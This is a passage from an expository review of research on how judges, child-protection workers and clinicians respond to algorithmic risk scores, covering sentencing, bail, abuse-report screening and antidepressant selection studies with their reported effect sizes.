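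Some facts about a defendant affect blame and risk in opposite directions. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame for a theft than a 40-year-old, but he is also more likely to steal again. Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, argue that a judge could in theory balance the two effects. They worry that she may never do this when she relies on a score, because many scores weight age heavily in ways she can't fully see.

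### Poverty as an excuse and as a warning

The law professor Sonja Starr reported an early test in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). She asked 83 law students to sentence hypothetical offenders and showed risk scores to only some of the students. Those who saw the scores gave risk more weight in their sentences. The study was small, and the students had never sentenced anyone.

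Skeem and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case, assigned at random, and chose probation, jail or prison, all of which the conviction allowed. In two versions the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version for each man included risk information, which was identical for both.

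| Chance of incarceration | No risk information | Risk information shown |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Better-off defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The judges were more lenient to the labourer without the score and to the technician with it. The reversal held after Skeem and colleagues controlled for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

If about 85 judges read each version, chance alone could produce differences of about 15 points between any two versions, so neither man's change is reliable on its own. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because the gap between the two men shifted by about 30 points, with a margin of error of about 21.

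Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes Skeem and colleagues' explanation. They think judges without a score saw poverty as a misfortune that partly excused the crime, and thought the technician had little excuse. The risk information prompted judges to think about future offending, where poverty counts against a defendant. They also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a much higher risk for the poorer man.

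This explanation has two parts, a shift in weight and a change in belief, and either could produce the reversal. Suppose a judge rates blame and risk from 0 to 10, gives blame a weight of 0.6 and risk 0.4, and sentences more harshly when the total is higher. She rates the labourer 5 for blame and 6 for risk, and the technician 7 for blame and 4 for risk.

| | Labourer | Technician |
|---|---|---|
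| Without the score | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Weights change to 0.4 for blame and 0.6 for risk | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Weights stay the same, risk ratings change to 7 and 3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Skeem and colleagues recorded only sentences, so they could not tell the second row from the third. The same is true of Starr's experiment.

Both men had the same score, so a judge who took it at face value would have rated them equally risky. She would then have given the technician the harsher sentence, however she weighed risk against blame, because he was more to blame. Judges who sentenced the labourer more harshly must therefore still have thought him riskier. They may have ignored the number and taken the score only as a reminder that risk matters, or they may have interpreted it differently for each man. A judge could defend interpreting it differently if she thought the score had missed something about poverty.

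Skeem and colleagues say that their experiment may overestimate the effect. They wrote a case in which probation and incarceration were both reasonable, which leaves the most room for irrelevant influences. They tested only one type of crime, which people may associate with poverty. Judges in a courtroom also see far more of the defendant than a written case can convey.

### Virginia's box for alternative punishment

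In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and planned to identify them with a risk score. In July 2002, the state introduced the score in all its courts for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. Stevenson and Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019; final version 2024).

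The score is a sum of points for things like criminal record, employment, marital status and age. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more previous stays in jail or prison add only 9. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets. The judge sees the recommended sentence on the cover page, and below it a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the officer or prosecutor ticks if the score falls under a cutoff. The judge can look up the exact score, but the form doesn't show how likely a person with that score is to reoffend.

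Someone one point below the cutoff is almost the same as someone one point above it, so a jump in sentences at that point must come from the recommendation box. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. Their sentences were also about 1.75 months longer, compared with an average of 10.7 months, according to *Online Appendix*, the supplement to the final version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023). Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which a low-risk recommendation made an offender more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny.

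These results show that the recommendation influenced judges, but they are weak evidence of how much weight judges gave to risk. Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. When the box is ticked, diversion counts as within the guidelines, so a judge can choose it without writing an explanation. Albright, an economist who studied algorithmic recommendations in bail decisions, likewise found that algorithms can change decisions by shifting incentives as well as by supplying predictions.

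Stevenson and Doleac's working paper found a more surprising case of this with Virginia's separate score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended range. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they could cite a low score to defend a lenient sentence if the offender later committed another crime. Stevenson and Doleac think this is the most likely explanation, partly because the form gave judges no probability of reoffending that could have changed their view of the average offender.

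For the nonviolent offenders, average rates of incarceration and new felony convictions barely changed. The estimates in the supplement are increases of 1.0 percentage point in the chance of incarceration (standard error 0.9) and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years (standard error 0.5). Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no drop in incarceration.

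The average stayed flat because longer sentences for some defendants offset shorter ones for others. In the working paper's estimates, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. The legislature had meant the score only to keep people out of prison, but judges seem to have also treated an empty box as a reason for a harsher sentence.

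Sentence length also rose more steeply with a defendant's predicted risk score after July 2002. The slope was about 29% steeper than before, according to the supplement. As with the steeper slope in Green and Chen's pretrial results, the cause could be better information about risk rather than more weight on it. The Virginia data can't separate these explanations because they don't record what judges believed.

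The score may not have given judges much better information. The Virginia score ranks a reoffender above someone who did not reoffend only 58% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data and reached 59%. A judge would have had little cause to revise her own sense of risk unless it was no better than guessing.

### Leniency to the young

Judges often set the recommendation aside. They diverted only 44% of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16% of those who were not. The supplement compares sentences for defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, before the same judge. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones. Sentences were also about 12% shorter for women and about 7% shorter for unemployed defendants, but about 13% longer for Black defendants.

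These gaps remained when Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for their own, more detailed risk estimate, so private knowledge about risk probably does not explain most of the judges' leniency toward young defendants. The judges seem to have kept treating youth, and probably other factors, as grounds for mercy, which the score does not cover. The longer sentences for Black defendants suggest that the influences a score leaves out can also include prejudice.

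Introducing the risk score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, according to the working paper. Estimates in the supplement range from 4.1 to 4.9 points, depending on how many years of data are included. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendation. The increase would have been 15 points in the working paper and between 7.6 and 15.8 points in the supplement, depending on how they defined full compliance. The actual increase was therefore between a quarter and a little over half of the simulated one.

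The working paper also looked at the judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. Even these judges raised incarceration for young defendants by about the same amount as other judges. Their use of the score coincided with a larger gap between Black and white defendants, of about 4 percentage points in the chance of incarceration, though the evidence for that figure is weak.

Some of the 56% who did not get diversion may have missed out because local alternatives to prison were inadequate. In *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018) surveyed Virginia judges and found that a strong majority thought risk should count for these offenders. A strong majority also said that the alternatives to prison in their area were inadequate at best. A judge with no treatment place to offer may send a low-risk offender to jail however much weight she gives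 to risk. Other judges dismissed the score itself, including one quoted by Stevenson and Doleac who said, "I also don't go to psychics".

Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if seeing a score gradually led them to think mainly about risk. The decline may also mean that they found the scores uninformative.

The leniency and harshness in the data may come partly from prosecutors, not only from judges. About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before a judge approves it.

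### When mercy looks like bad prediction

Suppose a judge diverts a 20-year-old with a high risk score from jail and jails a 45-year-old with a low one. She has made a mistake if her only aim is to prevent crime, but her decision may be what she intended if she also thinks the 20-year-old is less to blame. A researcher who assumes that judges care only about preventing crime will count her leniency as a prediction error.

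Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on algorithms and judges. It is the counterpart of omitted payoff bias, in which a comparison of judges with an algorithm unfairly favours the algorithm because the comparison ignores something for which the judges give up some accuracy on risk.

The problem is relevant to the best-known evidence that algorithms could outperform judges. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. They found that courts could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court.

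Kleinberg and colleagues knew that a risk score can cover only part of a judge's decision, and they chose to study bail partly for that reason. The law in the setting they studied required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so in principle judges had little else to weigh against it. The researchers also checked that their results held if judges cared about a defendant's job or marriage.

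Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this is enough. They expect judges to dislike jailing teenagers and young adults even where the only legal ground for jail is prevention. If they are right, earlier studies overestimated judges' errors. One of Kleinberg's own findings fits this objection. Judges were most likely to treat a low-risk defendant as high-risk when the current charge was serious, and to release a high-risk one when the charge was minor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret this as excessive attention to a vivid detail, but judges would also behave this way if they were giving some weight to blame, whether or not the law allowed it.

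Other evidence suggests that judges do make real errors. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to copy the judges' decisions, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model also copies judges' settled preferences, such as a reluctance to jail the young, so its advantage probably came from being more consistent than the judges, whose decisions vary from day to day. Some of that variation may still have been mercy, for example towards a defendant whose family came to court, a detail the records would not show. Ashesh Rambachan re-analysed the same data in 2024 with looser assumptions about what judges want, and still estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk.

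A judge who departs from risk is not necessarily balancing everything else carefully. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. In a 1975 study, judges said they considered a wide range of factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges decide this way without a score, a score that changed how they weighed the factors might replace one narrow rule with another.

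### Judges who override the score

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied when overriding a pretrial algorithm turns out well. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the random assignment of cases to judges, and they compared the judges' overrides with the algorithm by later misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and her colleagues found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

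To learn why, Angelova and colleagues went back to the case reports for details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived out of state. These details helped a model predict the decisions of the better judges, so those judges were probably using them. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. The study covered 62 judges, so the contrast between the two groups is only suggestive.

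Successful overrides of this kind come from better estimates of risk, because the judge knows something that the algorithm doesn't. An override made because of a consideration the algorithm omits would look like a failure in this analysis. For example, a judge who released a high-risk defendant because he was the only carer for a sick parent would count as a poor performer if the defendant then missed court. Jailing people because they live out of state is harder to defend as serving an omitted consideration. The usual reason for it is a belief that they will not come back for court, which the data did not support.

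### What a null result says about weights

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors and comes with a recommendation. The judge could release the defendant on a signature or set a small or large cash bond. The published results followed in 2023, and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported a further analysis in *PNAS* in 2025.

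When the judge had the assessment, the decision matched its recommendation 70% of the time. This figure alone is weak evidence of influence, because a judge who never saw the recommendation would still agree with it in many cases. Having the assessment did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were too lenient or too strict with respect to reoffending, either overall or when cases were split by sex or race. The assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the unaided judge's decisions, mostly because they called for cash bail too often.

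Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and the rest of the literature that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower odds of incarceration in courts that used the tools (odds ratio 0.63). An effect of that size could lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%, which would be more than modest. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak.

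The trial is the strongest single piece of evidence, and its null result limits how large some weight shifts could have been. If the assessment had made the judge more cautious overall, there would have been fewer mistaken releases and more needless cash bonds, but neither error rate changed significantly. If the judge had followed risk more closely and given less thought to hardship, total errors would probably have fallen, because this measure counts every departure from risk as an error. A weight shift can therefore look like an improvement in accuracy, and the trial found no such improvement either.

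The study could still have missed several kinds of shift in how judges weighed risk. If the 1,891 cases were split evenly and about 30% of defendants had the outcome, chance alone could produce a gap of around 4 percentage points between the halves, so an effect as large as the one on young defendants in Virginia could go unnoticed. The totals might also hardly change if judges who followed the assessment more closely made some mistakes because of its errors but avoided others by paying more attention to risk.

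The average can also stay the same while outcomes for particular defendants change a lot. In the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, the average chance of incarceration across the two defendants was about 53% both with and without the risk information. That average alone would show no effect, even though the risk information reversed which defendant, the labourer or the technician, was more likely to be incarcerated.

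Finally, a null result may mean that judges paid little attention to the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the frequent overrides, and the decline in Virginia, as signs that judges do not over-rely on these tools. That is reasonable evidence about automation bias in the courts researchers have studied, nearly all of them American, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court required judges to engage with the score, or if judges came to trust a more accurate one.

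A better test of the weights judges use would compare defendants who have the same score but differ on an omitted consideration, such as age, and check whether the difference in their treatment shrinks when the judge sees the score. Stevenson and Doleac could not do this directly because Virginia had no scores for people sentenced before 2002. The randomised trial could support this comparison because it produced scores even for cases in which the judge never saw them, but with 1,891 cases only a large change would be visible.

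## Child-protection workers who discount a risk score

The risk scores that child-protection agencies use leave out more than a judge's risk score does. When someone reports abuse or neglect, the software calculates a score from the family's past records and does not use the new report, which is what the worker has to judge.

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together*, a field experiment in Colorado, that workers often have only minutes to choose between sending an investigator and taking no further action. A child the agency does not visit may suffer further abuse or die. But Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that a needless investigation burdens a family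 and often stigmatises it, and that teachers and health workers, who fear liability, may report any hint of trouble.

A worker has to consider how immediate the danger is, how far to trust the person reporting it, what else is happening in the family, and whether a visit would do enough good to justify the intrusion. The law settles some cases. In Colorado, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no record, and a long record does not justify investigating a report that falls short of the legal definition of maltreatment.

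### What the Douglas County score covers

Douglas County, Colorado, uses a score from 1 to 20 to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within 24 months. Software computes it from 460 predictors in child-welfare and public-benefits records. When researchers studied it, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those scoring 20. The score therefore covers long-run risk, as far as old records can predict it.

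The score can omit further evidence about danger, such as a fresh injury or an unreliable witness, and separate reasons for or against acting, such as the harm an investigation does. A worker who thinks a score of 19 is too high because the agency has already dealt with the old problems is rejecting the estimate. If she accepts the 19 but closes the report because a visit would do more harm than good, she is letting another reason outweigh the risk. Only the second case shows how much weight she gives to risk when she believes the score.

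In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 filmed meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history, read the report and deliberated. Teams randomly assigned to use the tool looked at the score only after deliberating, and then made their final decision.

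When the score matched their own view, the teams noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which workers questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the teams, because they had to choose yes or no and these scores favoured neither answer. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team was indifferent to an 8.

A score of 8 was not neutral, because it meant a predicted chance of removal below 5%. The screen also showed this percentage, but the workers discussed only the score. They seem to have judged the score by its place between 1 and 20, so they discounted some information they had not taken in. A team could have picked a percentage above which it would lean towards investigating, but none did.

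### Three complaints and two changed decisions

When a score contradicted the team's judgement, workers looked for faults in the tool and seldom reconsidered their decision. Some complained that the score depended too much on history. In one case, a child was injured in a fight with her mother, and a worker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's earlier contact with the authorities. In another, the team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns behind the score were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

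Workers also suspected that the tool overreacted to particular facts, especially parents' drinking. They gave little weight to a drink-driving charge unless it pointed to a present threat, such as a parent driving the child while drunk. Finally, they said the tool lacked context. For example, one team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight.

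Some of this reasoning was sound, since the tool did not use the current report, but some was guesswork. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them. Eiermann and colleagues describe staff who had not read the training material or did not understand what the score meant.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pressed colleagues to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously, and the team changed its mind. The score contained no information about the cuts. It may have raised the team's estimate of the danger, as it should have, or made them less willing to leave a doubt unresolved. In the second case, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child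 already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, a worker no longer felt comfortable with that plan, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open report to combine the two.

In another discussion, workers felt pressure to make decisions they could justify. They worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a report "because of the score".

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between a report's score and whether teams investigated it (slope −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). This is weak evidence that the score had no influence. Given the margin of error, a report scoring 10 points higher than one with a 30% chance of investigation could have a chance anywhere from 14% to 43%. The test also lacks a comparison with teams that did not see the score, so the transcripts are better evidence than the regression. The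 workers knew researchers were filming them, and the county had only recently introduced the tool.

The meetings were part of a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025. According to Eiermann and colleagues, three of whom ran the trial, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and closed no fewer low-risk ones. They suggest that workers may have feared missing a child in danger. An estimate effect could also produce this result. A review of research on such tools by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an earlier version of the trial, which found that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5% and that staff relied on it less when they had better information from elsewhere. Grimon and Mills note that the trial was too small to show effects on children's welfare, partly because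 of the pandemic and because a family reported twice could move between the groups.

### Allegheny County's workers and their own criteria

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a similar 1-to-20 score in 2016. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) combined the county's records with interviews and concluded that workers had reduced the racial gap that following the tool would have produced. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) re-ran the analysis and got these results for reports where workers had discretion.

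| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| If workers had always followed the tool | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The rule in the last row would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. If the rule's rates fell in proportion to match the workers' total, the gap would still be about 14 points, so the workers were also choosing different families. Their gap had been almost as small before the tool arrived, so the tool did not make them more even-handed, but they did keep its scores from widening the gap.

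Their interviews suggested that workers' aims differed from the tool's target. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by that target to judging players at a game they are not playing. Workers' decisions matched the target for 50.4% of children, and the tool's decisions would have matched it for 48.4%. GroupLens (2022), a research group that includes one of the co-authors, quotes a worker in its summary of the study who discounted a ten-year-old prison sentence because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

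In an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues, described in the county's review, screeners rated each report from 1 to 3 on risk and from 1 to 3 on the severity of the present threat to the child's safety. Their decisions followed the product of the two ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score. The gap between long-run risk and present safety therefore appears in what workers did as well as in what they told interviewers.

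Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed the same county's screeners. According to the county's review, they found that screeners built a causal story from the details of each allegation and used it to decide whether to trust the score. The screeners did not know what data the tool used, so some re-ran it with slightly altered inputs to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, so discounting it was not always a free choice to weigh other things.

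During the tool's first year, a software fault showed some screeners the wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones displayed, so workers must have been getting much of their sense of risk from the case itself. They also found that decisions followed the risk of removal more closely after the tool was introduced, so workers still seem to have learned something from the correct scores.

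The county has since changed the tool, so these findings apply less well to the current version. Early versions also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect something other than serious maltreatment, and the model now predicts only removal. For families that score 18 to 20 and have a child under 16, the screen now shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the software selects an investigation by default. For families that score 12 or below and whose children are all at least seven, the screen shows a "low-risk protocol" label, and the default is no investigation. Supervisors often override both defaults.

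A default is closer to a recommendation than a bare score is, so the burden of departing from it may now matter more. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), which the county published, found that investigations rose substantially for children with the high-risk label. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), the county's summary, puts the overall increase at only 2 percentage points. The label therefore seems to have redirected investigations towards children with high scores, though the evaluation could not separate the label's effect from that of other policy changes made at the same time. The county's current page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use and intended to support professional judgement, not replace it.

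### Better choices without following the score

Grimon and Mills provide the strongest evidence that a partial decision aid can free people to attend to what it omits. Their trial ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers read each report aloud. For half the households, chosen at random, they could then look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The notes show that teams used the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

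Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by hospital records, which the workers did not see. In the February 2026 version of their paper, children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a fall of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. An index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an index change this large a little under 5% of the time, and an injury change this large about 7% of the time. The gains seem to have gone mainly to the worst-off children, though Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison. The trial was too small to detect effects on removals, and repeat reports did not clearly fall.

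The score did not make workers investigate more families, and the chance of an investigation was about the same at every score, with or without the tool. But when teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards (by 0.06 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.033), and investigators found an injury more often among the children they visited (by 5 percentage points from a base of 6%).

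Suppose ten families all score 20 and a team will investigate three of them. The score cannot help the team choose among the families, because it is the same for all ten. If the team chooses better after seeing it, they must be making better use of other information. The trial found this pattern at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. The number of such children was small, and a drop this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

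Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised a disorganised family history, so teams could consider the current allegation in light of it. They also think workers asked how much a further visit would help. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. Judges face the same question about bail when a pretrial score predicts rearrest without bail but not with it.

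The gains were concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in the half of reports where the team's notes recorded some uncertainty, and hardly changed in the rest. Harm also fell mainly in reports that took the team 15 minutes or more. This fits the idea that the score saved people from sorting through records when they had most to think about.

### How far the discussion notes show freed attention

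The teams' written notes are a more direct test. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time. Grimon and Mills interpret this as teams shifting their attention to information that the tool lacked.

The words support that interpretation only weakly. The time words include "new", "current" and "immediate", which refer to the present report, but also "past", "prior" and an abbreviation for "history", which refer to what the score covers. An increase in the second group would look more like the familiar effect in which a tool draws attention to what it covers. The family words are also ambiguous, because the tool lists a separate score for each child, and a note-taker copying down the scores may well write "older child" and "younger child". Grimon and Mills call this evidence suggestive, and they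 cannot rule out that any reminder of a family's history would have worked as well as the score.

The hospital results are stronger evidence than the notes because they do not depend on interpreting what workers wrote. For 11% of children in the group with the score, a temporary fault kept teams from seeing it when they looked for it. Those children did no better than the comparison group, so taking part in the trial does not alone explain the result.

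An earlier draft of the paper also reported that teams with the tool followed scores slightly less closely than teams without it, which would have meant they gave risk less weight. Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after removing 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings that never used the tool. So the trial shows better use of the information the tool omits, but no change in how closely decisions followed the score.

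Most of that information was further evidence about danger, such as custody or recent events. The trial shows less about considerations that compete with danger, such as intrusion. The best evidence on these considerations comes from Black children with below-average scores. Without the tool, they were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but with it, the two groups' rates were about the same. A low score seems to have given teams a reason to leave those families alone. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

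### Why these workers differ from lay participants

In Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, a score made lay people's decisions follow perceived risk more closely, whereas in Larimer County, showing child-protection workers a score did not make their decisions follow it more closely. The two measures are not identical, but the contrast is large enough to need an explanation.

Training is the most obvious explanation for the discounting, but the evidence for it is mixed. Larimer's workers practised on examples designed to stop them deciding by the score alone. In Douglas County, staff had a compulsory three-hour session, and several still did not know how to interpret the numbers. Allegheny also trained its screeners, but they still knew little about how the tool worked. Workers in all three places discounted scores, so discounting does not seem to require good training, though using a score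 well might.

Experience probably matters more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of call screeners, found that newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Experienced workers may have a settled sense of what matters besides the score, as judges seem to when they are lenient to young defendants, or they may be set in their ways. Either way, an agency with high staff turnover may gradually lose the people who discount the score.

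Discussion in teams could help because workers have to give colleagues reasons for their decisions, and one member may remember what another forgets. Larimer's teams had to decide unanimously. Larger teams there reduced some disparities more, but team size was not randomly assigned, and the benefit to children did not clearly depend on it. Workers can also discount a score without a team, as Allegheny's screeners did while working with a supervisor.

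Workers' knowledge of what the tool targets and ignores best explains why they discount its score. Supervisors in Larimer County correctly recalled at the end of the trial that the score only summarised history. The county had deliberately left the current allegation out of the model, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. Workers in Douglas County had a similar reason to look beyond the score, even when they were wrong about the details. Green and Chen's participants saw a short profile and had no call from a worried teacher to weigh against the percentage. People who know what a score leaves out can look for it, which is also the reason for prompting users to consider information missing from a model.

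Seeing the score late in the meeting may have the same effect. Douglas County's teams formed a view before they saw the score, and Larimer's teams heard the whole report first. Green and Chen's participants saw the score next to the profile, so the score could influence how they read the profile. No trial has separately varied training, team discussion, knowledge of what the score predicts, and when the score is shown, so these explanations remain tentative.

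Child-protection workers do not always discount a risk score. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, seeing the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports but did not change how they handled high-risk ones, and the effect faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Allegheny and Larimer tools, which gives her an interest in how they perform, but a modest, fading effect is not a flattering result.

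In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, the score had a larger influence. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in which supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. The score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which suggests that the score gave supervisors useful information and did not merely lead them to give risk more weight. Part of the fall could also come from the placements themselves, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that was first reported. Because the trial recorded only decisions, it cannot show whether supervisors also came to give long-run risk more weight relative to the harm of separating a child from her family.

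## Medical tools that cover one outcome or one kind of finding

Medicine ought to be the easiest field in which to test whether a partial decision aid changes how much weight people give each consideration. A patient can say how much she minds weekly injections or a high price, and a researcher can compare her answer with the prescription she gets. A defendant's own view of how much his liberty should count does not settle the matter in the same way. However, two detailed experiments on treatment advice, one on antidepressants and one on sepsis, measured how far clinicians agreed with a tool in cases that did not include the patient's preferences.

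A program that reads scans usually looks for only a few kinds of abnormality, so a clinician using it may neglect others, such as a tumour or a hernia. Researchers can study this neglect more directly than neglect of a patient's wishes, because a tumour is either there or not and a camera can record where the clinician looked.

### What treatment tools predict

*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, puts the response rate to antidepressants at roughly 42% to 53%. Clinicians mostly look for the right drug by trial and error, and each failed attempt can prolong a patient's illness by weeks or months. A tool that predicted which drug would work for a given patient would therefore be valuable, and many research groups are trying to build one.

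These tools typically predict a single outcome. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* describes a model, trained on a large claims database, that ranks antidepressants by the probability that treatment will fail. Its predictions were right about 63% of the time for a first course of treatment and 75% for later ones. The drugs it selected had failure rates 8% to 18% lower than under usual care or with a random choice among the usual drugs. The model uses a patient's age, other illnesses, other medicines and past antidepressants, but the claims do not record whether the patient would rather risk weight gain or poor sleep.

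Another model, in *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*, predicts a patient's response to each of the main classes of antidepressant. Average response is similar across the classes, although individuals vary widely. A clinician who knows only the averages has good reason to choose by side effects, price and the patient's wishes. The model gives her a ranking by predicted response as well. If the predicted differences are large and reliable, efficacy should decide more cases than before. But the ranking could also decide cases where the differences are small and give her little reason to prefer one class, as with the blood cancer drugs.

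Clinicians have noticed such gaps. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Jo and colleagues on a tool for planning how patients come off psychiatric drugs. Jo and colleagues found that the tool needed to account for whether a patient's insurance would cover her prescriptions and how well she understood health information, both of which it had left out.

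Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that developers choose what to predict mainly by what data they have and what they can easily test, such as death in intensive care or length of stay. In their view, the resulting tools give doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. Their argument draws on the literature, not an experiment. It explains why tools cover the outcomes they do, but the claim that these tools crowd out judgement needs separate evidence.

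Doctors may expect to resist a decision aid's influence. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI* (Yu, Talwalkar and co-workers, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One medical interviewee said the best clinicians fit their decisions to the patient rather than just picking whatever the statistics favour. That is a sincere account of good practice, but Green and Chen's participants also said their priorities had not changed when their decisions suggested otherwise. Interviews cannot show how doctors decide once a tool has shown them a ranking.

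### Antidepressant advice that was sometimes wrong

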